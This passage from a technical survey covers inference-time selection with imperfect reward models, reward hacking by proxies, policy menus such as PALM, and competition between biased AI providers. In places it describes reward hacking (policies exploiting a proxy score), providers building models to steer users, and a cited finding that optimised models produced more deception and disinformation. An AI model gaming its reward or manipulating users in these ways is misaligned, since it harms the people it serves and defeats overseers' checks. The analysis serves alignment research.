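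In the example, β = 0.02 gives a cutoff of about 0.80. The method then never accepts a mediocre response, accepts a good one about half the time, and always accepts a flawed one. Since good responses are 200 times as common as flawed ones, only about 1% of the selected responses are flawed. The average true reward is 0.89, slightly higher than best-of-N can achieve at any N, and it stays there as N grows.

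For rewards between 0 and 1 and enough draws, regret is at most a constant times

√(Kε²) + βK + ε²/β

Setting β to √(ε²/K) reduces this to order √(Kε²), which matches the unavoidable loss up to a constant. Performance can still decline as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but not below that level. The method needs more draws than best-of-N, of order 1/ε instead of ε^(−2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on K. Huang and colleagues prove that any method achieving this regret needs about that many.

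The researchers also tested both methods on school mathematics problems, drawing up to 8,192 responses per problem from a small language model, Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. The comparison is biased towards pessimism, because the researchers used the best β but did not tune N. Still, it suggests that the added complexity of pessimism matters mostly when the reward model is poor.

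*Soft best-of-N* is a simpler way to soften selection. It picks one of the N responses at random, with weights that grow exponentially with their scores. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) likewise find in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that it helps most when the reward model is poor. With weights of e^(10 × score), the average true reward in the example approaches about 0.86 as N grows.

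### Counting wins instead of rewards

Mean squared error is an awkward measure for a reward model trained on comparisons, because multiplying every score by ten changes the error but not which response wins. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead use *pairwise error*, which is roughly how often the reward model misorders two random responses from the reference policy. They measure success by *win rate*, the probability that the principal prefers the selected response to a fresh one from the reference policy, with ties counting half.

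By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Too large an N still does harm, and their remedy is simpler than pessimism. The chooser draws N responses and returns a random one from the top 1/M by score. The shortfall in win rate is then at most a constant times

E_M + M × (pairwise error) + 1/N

where E_M is the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the reference policy's. Increasing N now only helps, because M alone determines how hard the method selects. With M = 10 in the example, flawed responses make up 0.1% of all responses and so about 1% of the top tenth. The average true reward is again 0.89.

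The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different losses. Tiny scoring errors can misorder many pairs if most responses are almost equally good, and a reward model can order every pair correctly even when its scores are far off, so neither kind of error limits the other. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss of average reward. Win rate suits a principal who wants the better answer as often as possible, but it is a poor measure when some failures are much worse than others, since a clumsy sentence and a dangerous instruction can each count as one loss.

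Pairwise accuracy can also hide how soon large samples become harmful. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, best-of-N first improves and then deteriorates when correct responses have the higher mean but incorrect ones have the wider spread. Incorrect responses catch up at roughly

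N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Two hypothetical reward models each score correct responses one point higher than incorrect ones on average. The standard deviation for correct responses is 1 under both models, while for incorrect responses it is 1.5 under the first and 1.25 under the second. The models look almost equally good, since they rank a correct response above an incorrect one 71% and 73% of the time. But the formula puts the crossover at about 7 draws for the first and about 3,000 for the second.

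Yano and colleagues propose estimating this point without labels by fitting two bell curves to the scores and assuming that the higher-scoring curve represents the correct responses. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) also uses only the scores, and adjusts how cautious the selection is for each prompt according to how the highest scores are distributed. Both methods may be useful for setting N or β, but neither can detect when a reward model scores wrong responses well above correct ones.

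### When a proxy orders whole policies safely

A chooser can also use a reward model as a *proxy* for the principal's true reward function, either to rank whole policies or to train a new policy to maximise the proxy score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains a pair that the proxy and the true reward function rank in opposite orders. If the proxy is not hackable, switching to a policy in the set with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward.

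In one example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is safe, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. Leaving rooms out of the proxy is safe here only if their total value is no greater than the value of any single room that remains.

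Policies A, B and C show why the candidate set matters. Suppose the principal's true weight on helpfulness is 0.8 and the proxy's is 4/7.

| Policy | True utility | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The proxy is safe on these three policies, since it ties A with B but reverses no pair. It is no longer safe once lotteries are allowed. A lottery that runs A 90% of the time and C 10% of the time has a proxy score of 0.59 and a true utility of about 0.72. The proxy ranks B above this lottery, although the lottery's true utility is 0.12 higher.

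Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when the set includes every stochastic policy. A proxy is then safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward function does, or if one of the two functions rates all policies equally. Each policy can be represented as a point, and each reward function ranks the points along some direction. If the two directions differ, a small step can raise one reward and lower the other, and in a set without gaps some policy lies at the end of that step. The result also holds for the set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of all nearly deterministic ones.

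Skalse and colleagues state a theorem that, for any finite set of policies, there is always a safe proxy that distinguishes some policies without copying the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on a line, so if the principal prefers one of the two, any proxy that distinguishes them ranks them either correctly or backwards. The theorem does not show that training will find a safe proxy.

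Safety in this sense is also different from low regret. The proxy in the table is safe, but a chooser who breaks the tie in favour of B loses 0.16. A proxy that scored A at 0.8, C at 0.5 and B at 0.3 would be hackable, but choosing the policy with the highest score would give zero regret. For a single choice from a finite list, the proxy only has to score the best policy highest. Hackability matters more when training keeps moving to policies with higher proxy scores.

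A correct reward function doesn't solve the problem if the chooser predicts each policy's results with a faulty simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that a simulator can also reverse the order of policies, and that a safe imperfect simulator may not exist even when the candidate set is finite. The paper also proves a limit on the size of the reversals. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and the simulator's transition probabilities are off by at most 0.001 in total variation, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Over an effective horizon of 10 steps, the simulator's prediction of each policy's total reward is off by at most about 0.1, out of a possible 10. Over 100 steps, the limit is about 10 out of 100.

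### Small reward error and large regret

Training a policy to maximise the reward model without restriction is like letting N grow without limit. In the example with three kinds of response, the resulting policy produces only flawed ones. The mean squared error is still 0.001, but regret against the good responses is 0.9.

A small average error rules this out only if it is small compared with the probability of the rarest response. A response with probability p and scoring error Δ contributes pΔ² to the mean squared error, so if the mean squared error is ε², Δ can be as large as ε/√p. To guarantee that every error is below 0.1 when the rarest response has a probability of one in a million, the mean squared error must be below 10⁻⁸. Long responses from a language model often have probabilities far below one in a million.

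Choosing from a short list of finished policies is safer. If the reward model's average score for each policy is within Δ of that policy's true average reward, the policy with the highest score is at most 2Δ worse than the best one on the list. But the chooser has to measure this error on each candidate's own responses, because a reward model may be accurate on the reference policy's responses and badly wrong about those of a candidate trained to maximise its score.

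### What a chooser can check

The bounds of Huang and colleagues depend on ε and K for each prompt, and a chooser normally knows neither. The principal can estimate the average error across prompts by rating a random sample of responses. K is harder to estimate because it depends on which responses are truly good.

A random sample can also miss rare errors, which makes the reward model look perfect. If the principal finds no flawed responses among n, the chooser can be 95% confident only that their true share is below about 3/n. Best-of-N can return flawed responses up to N times as often as they occur, so to keep the risk of returning one below 5%, the principal must rate about 60N responses, or 6,000 for N = 100.

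Checking a proxy's ranking of n policies requires asking the principal to compare each neighbouring pair. This takes n − 1 comparisons, the same number needed to find the best policy without a proxy.

Testing the responses the method selects takes much less effort. The chooser runs best-of-100 on 60 new prompts and asks the principal to judge the 60 selected responses. If all of them are acceptable, the chooser can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, without assuming anything about the reward model. The chooser can then compare best-of-20 and best-of-100 as two more candidate policies. Skalse and colleagues similarly advise using a learned reward to find a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deploying it. The test does not rule out failures rarer than a few per cent, or failures on prompts unlike those in the sample.

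## Proofs about short menus of policies

Before meeting any principal, a chooser can also train a *menu*, a small set of policies that contains a near-best one for every utility function in a class. Papers often call this a portfolio. A company could offer a menu to its customers, and a developer could use one to see which trade-offs are possible before choosing a single model.

### From the Pareto front to a menu

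The *Pareto front* is the set of outcome vectors that no other candidate dominates. A *coverage set* contains a best policy for every utility function in a class. For monotone utilities, this means one policy for each vector on the Pareto front, according to the survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019). For linear utilities, it is enough to have a *convex coverage set*, which contains a best policy for each weighting and is usually much smaller. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that the Pareto front often contains infinitely many policies, especially when policies can act at random.

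A menu can be shorter than a coverage set because it only has to contain near-best policies. Its quality depends on its largest gap:

max over w of [ best utility among all candidates − best utility on the menu ]

| Menu | Largest gap | Reached at |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | w = 0 |
| B | 0.30 | w = 0 and w = 1 |
| A and B | 0.30 | w = 0 |
| A and C | 0.05 | w = 1/2 |
| A, B and C | 0 | – |

For a menu of one, this is the minimax regret rule again, and it picks B. But the best menu of two is A and C. Each is a poor choice alone but suits the principals whom the other serves badly. Together they fall short only for the weights at which B is best, and by at most 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05. Starting with B and adding one policy would still leave a gap of 0.30.

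A short menu can give every principal close to the best possible utility even when there are infinitely many candidate policies. Suppose training can produce any pair of non-negative scores whose squares sum to 1, so the Pareto front is a quarter circle and every weighting has a different best policy. If the angle between a policy's scores and the principal's weights is φ, the policy gives the principal a fraction cos φ of the best possible utility. Three policies at 15, 45 and 75 degrees put every principal within 15 degrees of one of them, so every principal can get at least 96.6% of the best utility. Six evenly spaced policies raise that minimum to 99.1%.

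### How PALM builds a menu

Kim and colleagues give a three-stage algorithm, PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs), for building such menus. It assumes that utility is linear in d known reward functions and that a training procedure can find the best policy for any given weights.

PALM first reduces the infinitely many weightings to a finite grid. It sets the largest weight to 1 and lets each other weight be 0, α, α(1 + μ), α(1 + μ)² and so on up to 1, with 1 included. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1. With two objectives, α = 0.2 and μ = 0.4, the smaller weight can be 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.39, 0.55, 0.77 or 1 times the larger. This gives 13 values of w: 0, 0.17, 0.22, 0.28, 0.35, 0.43, 0.5 and the mirror images above 0.5.

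The grid uses proportional steps in the interior and a single fixed step from 0 to α near the edges. An evenly spaced grid distorts small weights, since rounding a weight of 0.05 to 0.1 doubles that objective's influence. A purely proportional grid would need more and more points as a weight approached zero.

The grid is enough because each policy's utility changes little between similar weightings. If no policy's utility changes by more than ξ between two weightings, the best achievable utility also changes by at most ξ, so a policy that is best for one weighting is within 2ξ of optimal for the other.

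**Lazy search.** Training a policy for every grid point would give a valid menu, but each policy may require a full fine-tuning run. PALM therefore tracks, for each grid point, the highest utility that any policy trained so far achieves there and an upper limit on what any policy could achieve. It trains a new policy only where the gap between the two is too large, starting with the widest gap.

One way to get upper limits on the best achievable utility is to use its values at two weights. Each policy's utility is a straight line in w, and the best achievable utility is the maximum of these lines, so between the two weights it never rises above the straight line joining those values.

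Suppose the chooser tolerates a gap of 0.05. Training at w = 0 produces C, and training at w = 1 produces A, each worth 0.9. The upper limit at w = 1/2 is then 0.9, but A and C are worth only 0.55 there, so PALM trains at w = 1/2 and gets B, worth 0.6. The new upper limit falls in a straight line from 0.9 at w = 0 to 0.6 at w = 1/2, then rises in a straight line to 0.9 at w = 1. The largest remaining gap is about 0.043, at w = 3/7 and w = 4/7. This is below 0.05, so the search stops after three training runs instead of 13. The upper limit also proves that no policy that training could produce beats the best of these three by more than about 0.043 at any w.

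PALM's last step, pruning, removes policies that the menu doesn't need. A policy "covers" a grid point if its utility there is within the tolerance of the upper limit. A covers the seven grid points from 0.5 upwards, C covers the seven from 0.5 downwards, and B covers only three. PALM repeatedly picks the policy that covers the most uncovered points, so it selects A and C and drops B. It still had to train B to show that the menu could leave it out.

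This greedy method may not find the shortest possible menu, which can be very hard to find. In *Efficient Algorithms for k-Regret Minimizing Sets*, Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2017) study a closely related database problem, which is to choose a few records that include a high-scoring one for every possible weighting of their attributes. They prove that this problem is NP-complete with three or more attributes, but efficient exact methods exist for two.

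### What the size bound is worth

PALM's training objective is the weighted reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Let R be the largest total that any policy's average rewards can reach, ignoring signs, and let F be the largest penalty. Kim and colleagues prove that for every weighting, if the best achievable value is not negative, the menu contains a policy worth at least

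(1 − 2μ) × (best achievable value) − 3dαR − 2μF

and that the menu's size is at most

d × (2 + (6/μ) ln(1/α))^(d−1)

For μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the size bound is about 557 policies for two objectives, 232,000 for three and 86 million for four. The guarantee is also loose. In the running example R is 1.2, so even without a penalty the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.25 at w = 1, while the loss from a menu of just A and C never exceeds 0.05.

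The size bound is loose partly because the proof uses a simplifying inequality. With these settings, the grid itself has only 285 points for two objectives and about 61,000 for three. Most of the remaining slack comes from counting a separate policy for every grid point, when neighbouring points can usually share one. In the experiments, the largest menus reported for each task had three to six policies.

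The bound still shows that a finite menu exists, however many policies training can produce and however many principals the menu must serve. It also suggests that the menu may grow exponentially with the number of objectives. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable, because covering a sphere in d dimensions to a fixed small angle takes exponentially many policies as d rises. But the bound is no guide to how many policies a developer should train. The upper limits computed during the search are more informative, because they apply to the policies actually trained.

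The bound on menu size is much smaller when each principal is known to care about only a few objectives. With 19 objectives and the same settings, the general bound is about 10⁴⁵ policies. If no principal gives weight to more than two objectives, the chooser can build a menu for each of the 171 possible pairs, which lowers the bound to about 95,000.

The guarantee also depends on how good the training is. Suppose a policy worth 0.7 at w = 1/2 exists but training finds only B, worth 0.6. The upper limits are then too low, and a menu of A and C is 0.15 short of the best instead of 0.05. Kim and colleagues show that a known limit on training error adds to the menu's possible loss. Without such a limit, they measure the menu against what the training method can achieve rather than the true best. The penalty needs similar care, because a principal who doesn't mind a policy being far from the reference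 policy may prefer one that scored lower in training because of the penalty.

### Menus for different ideas of fairness

PALM's menus grow quickly because each extra objective adds another unknown weight. An earlier paper, *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025), considers a class of utilities with only one unknown number. A policy affects N stakeholders, each with their own reward function, and the principal treats them all alike but has not decided how much to favour the worst off. The utility is a *p-mean* of the stakeholders' rewards x₁ to x_N:

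( (x₁^p + … + x_N^p) / N )^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low rewards count for more. The limit as p approaches 0 is the geometric mean, and as p approaches minus infinity, only the worst-off stakeholder counts.

The algorithm builds a menu that contains, for every p up to 1, a policy achieving at least a fraction α of the best possible p-mean. (This α is unrelated to PALM's.) The algorithm relies on the fact that a p-mean never falls as p rises.

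1. Train the best policy for p = −ln N / ln(1/α). At this p, the p-mean is at most 1/α times the lowest reward, so the same policy is good enough for every lower p.
2. Search for a higher value of p up to which the current policy is certain to stay within the fraction α.
3. Train the best policy for that p, add it to the menu, and repeat until the menu covers p = 1.

The best achievable p-mean rises by a factor of more than 1/√α with each new policy. If the largest possible reward per step is κ times the smallest, the total rise is at most a factor of κ. The number of policies is therefore at most 1 + 2 ln κ / ln(1/α). For rewards between 0.5 and 1 and α = 0.9, there are at most 14 policies, regardless of the number of stakeholders N. The number of training runs depends on N only through ln ln N.

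Such a short menu is possible because the class is narrow. If helpfulness and caution in the running example stand for the rewards of two stakeholders, A and C have p-means of at most 0.55 for every p up to 1, while B always has 0.6, so B alone is a perfect menu. A principal who wants to favour one stakeholder is outside the class, and B could give them 0.30 less than their best policy would. The three policies in the paper's health-programme example affect age and education groups differently, but their guarantee is weaker. With α = 0.6, a principal could lose up to 40% of the best achievable p-mean.

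*K-Regret Queries Using Multiplicative Utility Functions* (2016) allows both unequal weights and a preference for balance. With two objectives, its utilities have the form

(w₁x₁^b + w₂x₂^b)^(1/b)

where b is between 0 and 1. For b = 0.5, a menu of 20 options drawn from a database loses at most about 17% of the best utility for any weights. With d objectives, halving this bound takes roughly 2^(d−1) times as many options, so allowing unequal weights brings back the exponential growth.

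### An option that no weighting selects

PALM's guarantee applies only to principals with linear utility. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four options and two objectives. In the table, w is the weight on the first objective.

| Option | First objective | Second objective | Linear utility | Undominated? | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
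| 1 | 1 | 0 | w | Yes | w is at least 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | w is at most 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.4w | No | Never |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.35w | Yes | Never |

Option 4 is undominated, because option 1 scores lower on the second objective and option 2 scores lower on the first. But it is not the best option under any weighting, just like B with its scores lowered to 0.5. It comes closest at w = 1/2, where its weighted score is 0.475 and options 1 and 2 both score 0.5. At the end of the example, the paper mistakenly names option 3 as the undominated option that no linear weighting selects. Option 4 beats option 3 on both objectives, and a few lines earlier the paper correctly lists options 1, 2 and 4 as undominated.

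A menu of options 1 and 2 contains a best option for every linear utility. But suppose a principal's utility is the first score to the power 0.8 times the second to the power 0.2. Option 4 is then worth about 0.56, option 2 is worth 0.5 and option 1 is worth 0. The loss is total for a principal who accepts only options scoring at least 0.6 on the first objective and 0.3 on the second, because neither option on the menu qualifies. Any undominated outcome vector can be the only one that meets some principal's thresholds, so a menu that must suit every monotone utility has to include all of them.

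Choosing at random between policies sometimes removes the problem. Using option 1 with probability 0.3 and option 2 with probability 0.7 gives average scores of 0.65 and 0.35, which is better than option 4. Qiu and colleagues prove that once policies can act at random, every undominated policy is best for some set of positive weights. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) describes how a chooser can use this result by keeping a small convex coverage set and mixing its policies to reach the rest of the front.

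Mixing works only if the principal cares about averages. Someone who needs a score of at least 0.3 on the second objective every time would reject this lottery, because option 1 scores 0 whenever it comes up. In 2019, *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* reported no known research on building coverage sets for principals who judge each run separately. The later p-means algorithm handles this case only for p-means.

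A chooser can also find undominated options such as option 4 without lotteries, by replacing the weighted sum with *Tchebycheff scalarisation*. This method measures how far each option falls short of the best available score on each objective, multiplies the shortfalls by the weights, and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Here the best available scores are 1 and 0.5. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the largest weighted shortfalls of options 1 to 4 are 0.30, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.14, so the method picks option 4. Qiu and colleagues prove that for each undominated policy, there are positive weights with which the method finds it.

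Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use a smoothed version of this rule to train one model that takes the weights as an input. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, they prove that each set of positive weights leads to exactly one undominated outcome vector, and that this vector changes continuously with the weights. Such a model could replace a menu of policies, though the principal would still have to know which weights to use.

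### Picking from the menu

A menu's guarantee applies only to the policy on it that is best for each principal, so the principal still has to pick well. With a menu of A and C, a wrong pick can still leave the principal up to 0.70 worse off. Zintgraf and colleagues argue that research has concentrated on producing sets of policies and neglected how people choose from them.

A short menu makes selection easier because a principal can compare every policy directly and a developer can test each one thoroughly. With a menu of A and C, one truthful comparison limits the loss to 0.05, but no one can learn from it that a principal with w = 1/2 would have preferred B.

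## Proofs about choosing among competing AI providers

Companies that sell AI models may build them to influence what their customers do. Collina and colleagues study when competition between these companies still gives the principal a near-best policy.

The principal here is a user who must choose an action without knowing some relevant fact, such as which drug a patient needs. Each of k providers has information about that fact and commits to a model, which determines what the user can learn by talking to it. The user's utility u and provider i's utility Uᵢ both lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the fact and the user's action.

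The main assumption is that for every action and every possible state of the facts,

| w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u | ≤ ε

for some non-negative weights that add up to 1 and some constant c. The set of all such weighted averages is the *convex hull* of the providers' utilities, so the reward class contains every utility function within ε of that hull, give or take a constant. Nobody has to know the weights.

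### Two drug makers whose biases cancel

Suppose a doctor chooses between drug X, made by firm 1, and drug Y, made by firm 2. The doctor's utility is 0.7 for the right drug and 0.3 for the wrong one. Each firm's utility is the doctor's utility plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its own drug, or minus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its rival's.

| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
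|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| X | Y | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Y | X | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Y | Y | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Both firms are badly misaligned, because each prefers its own drug for every patient. But the average of their utilities equals the doctor's in every row, so the assumption holds with ε = 0.

In the *best-AI selection game*, the providers commit to their models at the same time. The user calculates the expected utility of relying on each model, then uses only the best one. Rejected providers still care about the user's actions, just as a drug maker cares what a doctor prescribes even when the doctor uses a rival's model. The providers are in a *Nash equilibrium* if none could do better by changing its model while the others keep theirs.

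Suppose 60% of patients need X and both firms' models can identify those patients. The table gives average utilities when the doctor relies on each of four models.

| Model | Doctor | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends X to everyone | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Recommends Y to half of those who need X, otherwise accurate | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Recommends X to a quarter of those who need Y, otherwise accurate | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
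| Always accurate | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

If firm 1 had no competitor, it would recommend X to everyone, and the doctor would do no better than without a model. Firm 2 can attract the doctor with the second model, which is slightly more useful and favours Y. Firm 1 can win the doctor back with the third model, and firm 2 can then respond with the accurate one. After that, neither firm can attract the doctor with a worse model.

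The doctor's utility is the average of the two firms' utilities in every row. So whenever the doctor gets less than 0.70, at least one firm does too, and that firm would gain if the doctor used an accurate model. The firm can make this happen by offering such a model.

### The proof

The general theorem is that in every Nash equilibrium of the selection game, the user's expected utility is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned provider would give. Let M be the model that such a provider would deploy, and let E be an equilibrium outcome. Let u(M) and Uᵢ(M) be the expected utilities when the user relies on M, and let u(E) and Uᵢ(E) be those in equilibrium.

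1. Suppose the theorem is false, so u(E) < u(M) − 2ε. Then M would be better for the user than any model on offer.
2. If any provider switched to M, the user would choose that provider. The user deals with nobody else, so the outcome would be the same whichever provider switched.
3. In equilibrium, no provider can gain by switching, so Uᵢ(M) ≤ Uᵢ(E) for every i.
4. Multiplying each inequality by wᵢ and adding them up gives Σ wᵢUᵢ(M) ≤ Σ wᵢUᵢ(E). This step needs the weights to be non-negative.
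5. By the main assumption, the left side is at least u(M) − c − ε and the right side is at most u(E) − c + ε.
6. Therefore u(M) − c − ε ≤ u(E) − c + ε, which means that u(E) ≥ u(M) − 2ε. This contradicts step 1.

Step 5 uses the assumption only for the outcomes that arise under M and in equilibrium, so the providers' utilities can differ greatly from the user's on other outcomes. Providers with zero weight can have any aims.

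Real providers also charge their customers. A fixed fee strengthens the argument, because a provider that wins the user by switching to M also collects the fee. Revenue that grows with use is more worrying, because it gives every provider the same reason to encourage use, whether or not the extra use benefits the user.

### Users who consult every provider

Collina and colleagues prove two other results for users who talk to all the providers before acting. The proof above does not carry over directly, because if one provider switches to M, the others still influence the user, and the outcome may depend on which provider switched. The inequalities in step 3 then describe different outcomes, so their sum no longer gives a comparison with M.

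One result restores the 2ε guarantee by assuming that the outcome does not depend on who switches. The assumption holds if M can teach the user the best action given everything the user and the providers know, since the user will take that action whoever recommends it. A conversation long enough for a provider to reveal all its information would be enough.

For the other result, the user only has to be able to learn roughly how good each action is, but must follow a fixed routine. The user honestly reports the expected utility of every action in each round, then picks an action at random, with probabilities that rise steeply with expected utility. Each side's information must also be less useful to someone who already has the other's. The error terms in the bound shrink very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two possible actions, one error term stays above 0.1 until the conversation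 exceeds 10¹⁴ rounds, so the bound is no guide to real conversations.

### Opposing biases without competition

Opposing biases do not help if the providers ignore each other. In an example by Collina and colleagues, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, who both know whether the defendant is guilty. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets the judge's score after a conviction and nothing after an acquittal, and the reverse is true for the defence lawyer. The lawyers' scores always add up to the judge's, so the main assumption holds exactly, apart from a harmless change of scale.

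Suppose each lawyer acts as if the judge heard nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no information convicts everyone. The defence lawyer vouches for all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones. Half of the defendants vouched for are then innocent, and the judge acquits them all because this judge acquits when the odds are even. The judge averages 5/3, which is no better than convicting everyone. Accurate verdicts would average 2. These strategies are not an equilibrium, because the prosecutor could double their own average, from 2/3 to 4/3, by revealing everything. In any equilibrium, the judge would average 2, because the 2ε guarantee applies with ε = 0.

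In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study a user who faces a single misaligned provider. The user guesses the answers to several yes-or-no questions and scores a point for each correct guess. The provider knows the answers and wants the user to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the provider does this as well as it can, the user's expected score is at most 1.5 times what it would be without the provider. When the answers are independent, the user gains nothing from the provider.

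### Can the user tell which model is best?

The selection game assumes that the user can rank the deployed models by their true expected utility. Collina and colleagues suggest that a user or employer could do this during an evaluation period before signing a contract. They acknowledge that the user also has to draw correct conclusions from a model's output and act on them optimally.

How realistic this is depends on whether the user later learns the right action. The third model in the drug example gives the wrong recommendation to 10% of patients. If the doctor later learns which drug each patient needed, a trial on 30 patients has about a 96% chance of exposing at least one error. If the doctor sees only whether each patient recovers, telling the models apart takes far more cases.

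The proof still holds if the user makes small mistakes in ranking the models. If the user's estimate of each model's utility is off by at most η, the user will still switch to M whenever it is more than 2η better than the current model. The user then loses at most the larger of 2ε and 2η. But this bound on the error must hold for every model a provider might build, including models designed to seem better than they are. If the doctor overrates the model that recommends X to everyone by 0.1 and underrates the accurate one by 0.1, they appear to be worth 0.64 and 0.60, and the doctor picks the wrong one.

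El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, give a reason to expect such errors. They optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These results do not contradict the theorem, because the audiences were not ranking models by their true utility, but they suggest that competition can make outcomes worse when users judge models by their appeal. Public rankings of models have the same weakness if they are based on first impressions.

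### Can the providers build it?

Step 2 assumes that every provider with a positive weight could deploy M. The providers must therefore know enough about the user's utility function to work out which model the user would like best, even if the function is hidden from whoever analyses the market. Collina and colleagues assume this knowledge and do not explain how providers would get it. Competition gives providers a reason to find out what the user wants, but they would still need comparison queries, labelled examples or something similar to do so.

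Providers also need the right information. Suppose only firm 1 can tell which drug a patient needs. Firm 2 can't build an accurate model, so firm 1 can recommend X to everyone without losing the doctor to firm 2, and the doctor stays at 0.54. A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), addresses this case. When providers know different things, its guarantee compares the user's utility with what a perfectly aligned provider could achieve using only the information that all the relevant providers share. One well-informed provider among several ignorant ones may therefore help the user little.

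### Will the market reach equilibrium?

Collina and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games than theirs. As Yachbes and Tardos note, earlier work on games with several competing advisers proved that finding one adviser's best response is NP-hard. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so no known algorithm solves either problem quickly in every case.

These results seem less damaging than they sound, because the proof only considers providers switching to M, so they need not have found their best responses among all possible models. If no provider could gain more than τ by switching to M, the same steps show that the user loses at most 2ε + τ. τ could be the cost of developing a new model. In the drug example, firm 2 can gain at most 0.12 by responding to the model that gives the doctor 0.66. If developing a new model would cost firm 2 the equivalent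 of 0.15, the doctor stays at 0.66.

Agreements between providers are a more serious problem. A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one provider changing its model alone. Moving from "X for everyone" to the accurate model lowers firm 1's utility by 0.08 and raises firm 2's by 0.40. If a point of utility is worth ten times as much money to firm 1 as to firm 2, firm 1 could pay firm 2 not to compete, leaving both firms better off and the doctor worse off.

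The theorem also depends on providers keeping the models they commit to. A provider that can change its model after the user has signed a contract could offer M during the evaluation and something worse afterwards. Collina and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that training is expensive and a deployed model's weights are fixed, but they accept that a different theory may be needed as AI agents change more over time.

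### Biases that all providers share

Averaging cancels biases that point in different directions, but not those that all the providers share. Suppose a third, off-patent drug that neither firm sells is the best treatment for some patients, but each firm's utility is 0.3 lower whenever the doctor prescribes it. No weighting of the two firms removes this penalty. With the best choice of c, ε rises from 0 to 0.15, so the doctor's guaranteed utility falls from 0.70 to 0.40. The actual loss may be smaller, but the theorem no longer rules out a large one.

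Collina and colleagues offer a second argument for their assumption, based on failed attempts at alignment. If every developer tries to copy the user's utility function, and each copy has independent random errors that average zero, a simple average of enough copies will be close to the original. With 10 possible actions, 100 possible states, ε = 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, their formula requires about 2,120 providers. A well-chosen weighted average might need far fewer.

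Having too few providers is a smaller problem than having providers whose errors are not independent. Developers often train on similar data and learn from similar human raters, so their models are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and adding more providers does not average those out. In simulations, Collina and colleagues found that competition does not always help when the main assumption fails.

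A designer who controls the providers' rewards can use opposing biases more directly. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, consider two AI agents that each choose a number. The designer wants both to match a target that only the agents can see, but each agent prefers to miss it by its own hidden bias. The designer knows only how the biases are related, for example that they are equal and opposite. The rewards depend on the gap between the agents' choices. In equilibrium, this gap reveals the biases, so the rewards can offset them. With biases of 0.3 and −0.3, one version of the scheme cuts each agent's error from 0.3 to 0.03, and other versions make it as small as the designer likes.

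This scheme could suit a developer training two models, but not a customer, who has no control over providers' rewards. It also fails to reach the ideal outcome if the two biases can take any combination of values. Bergemann and colleagues leave open which scheme would be best in that case.

### One model for many users

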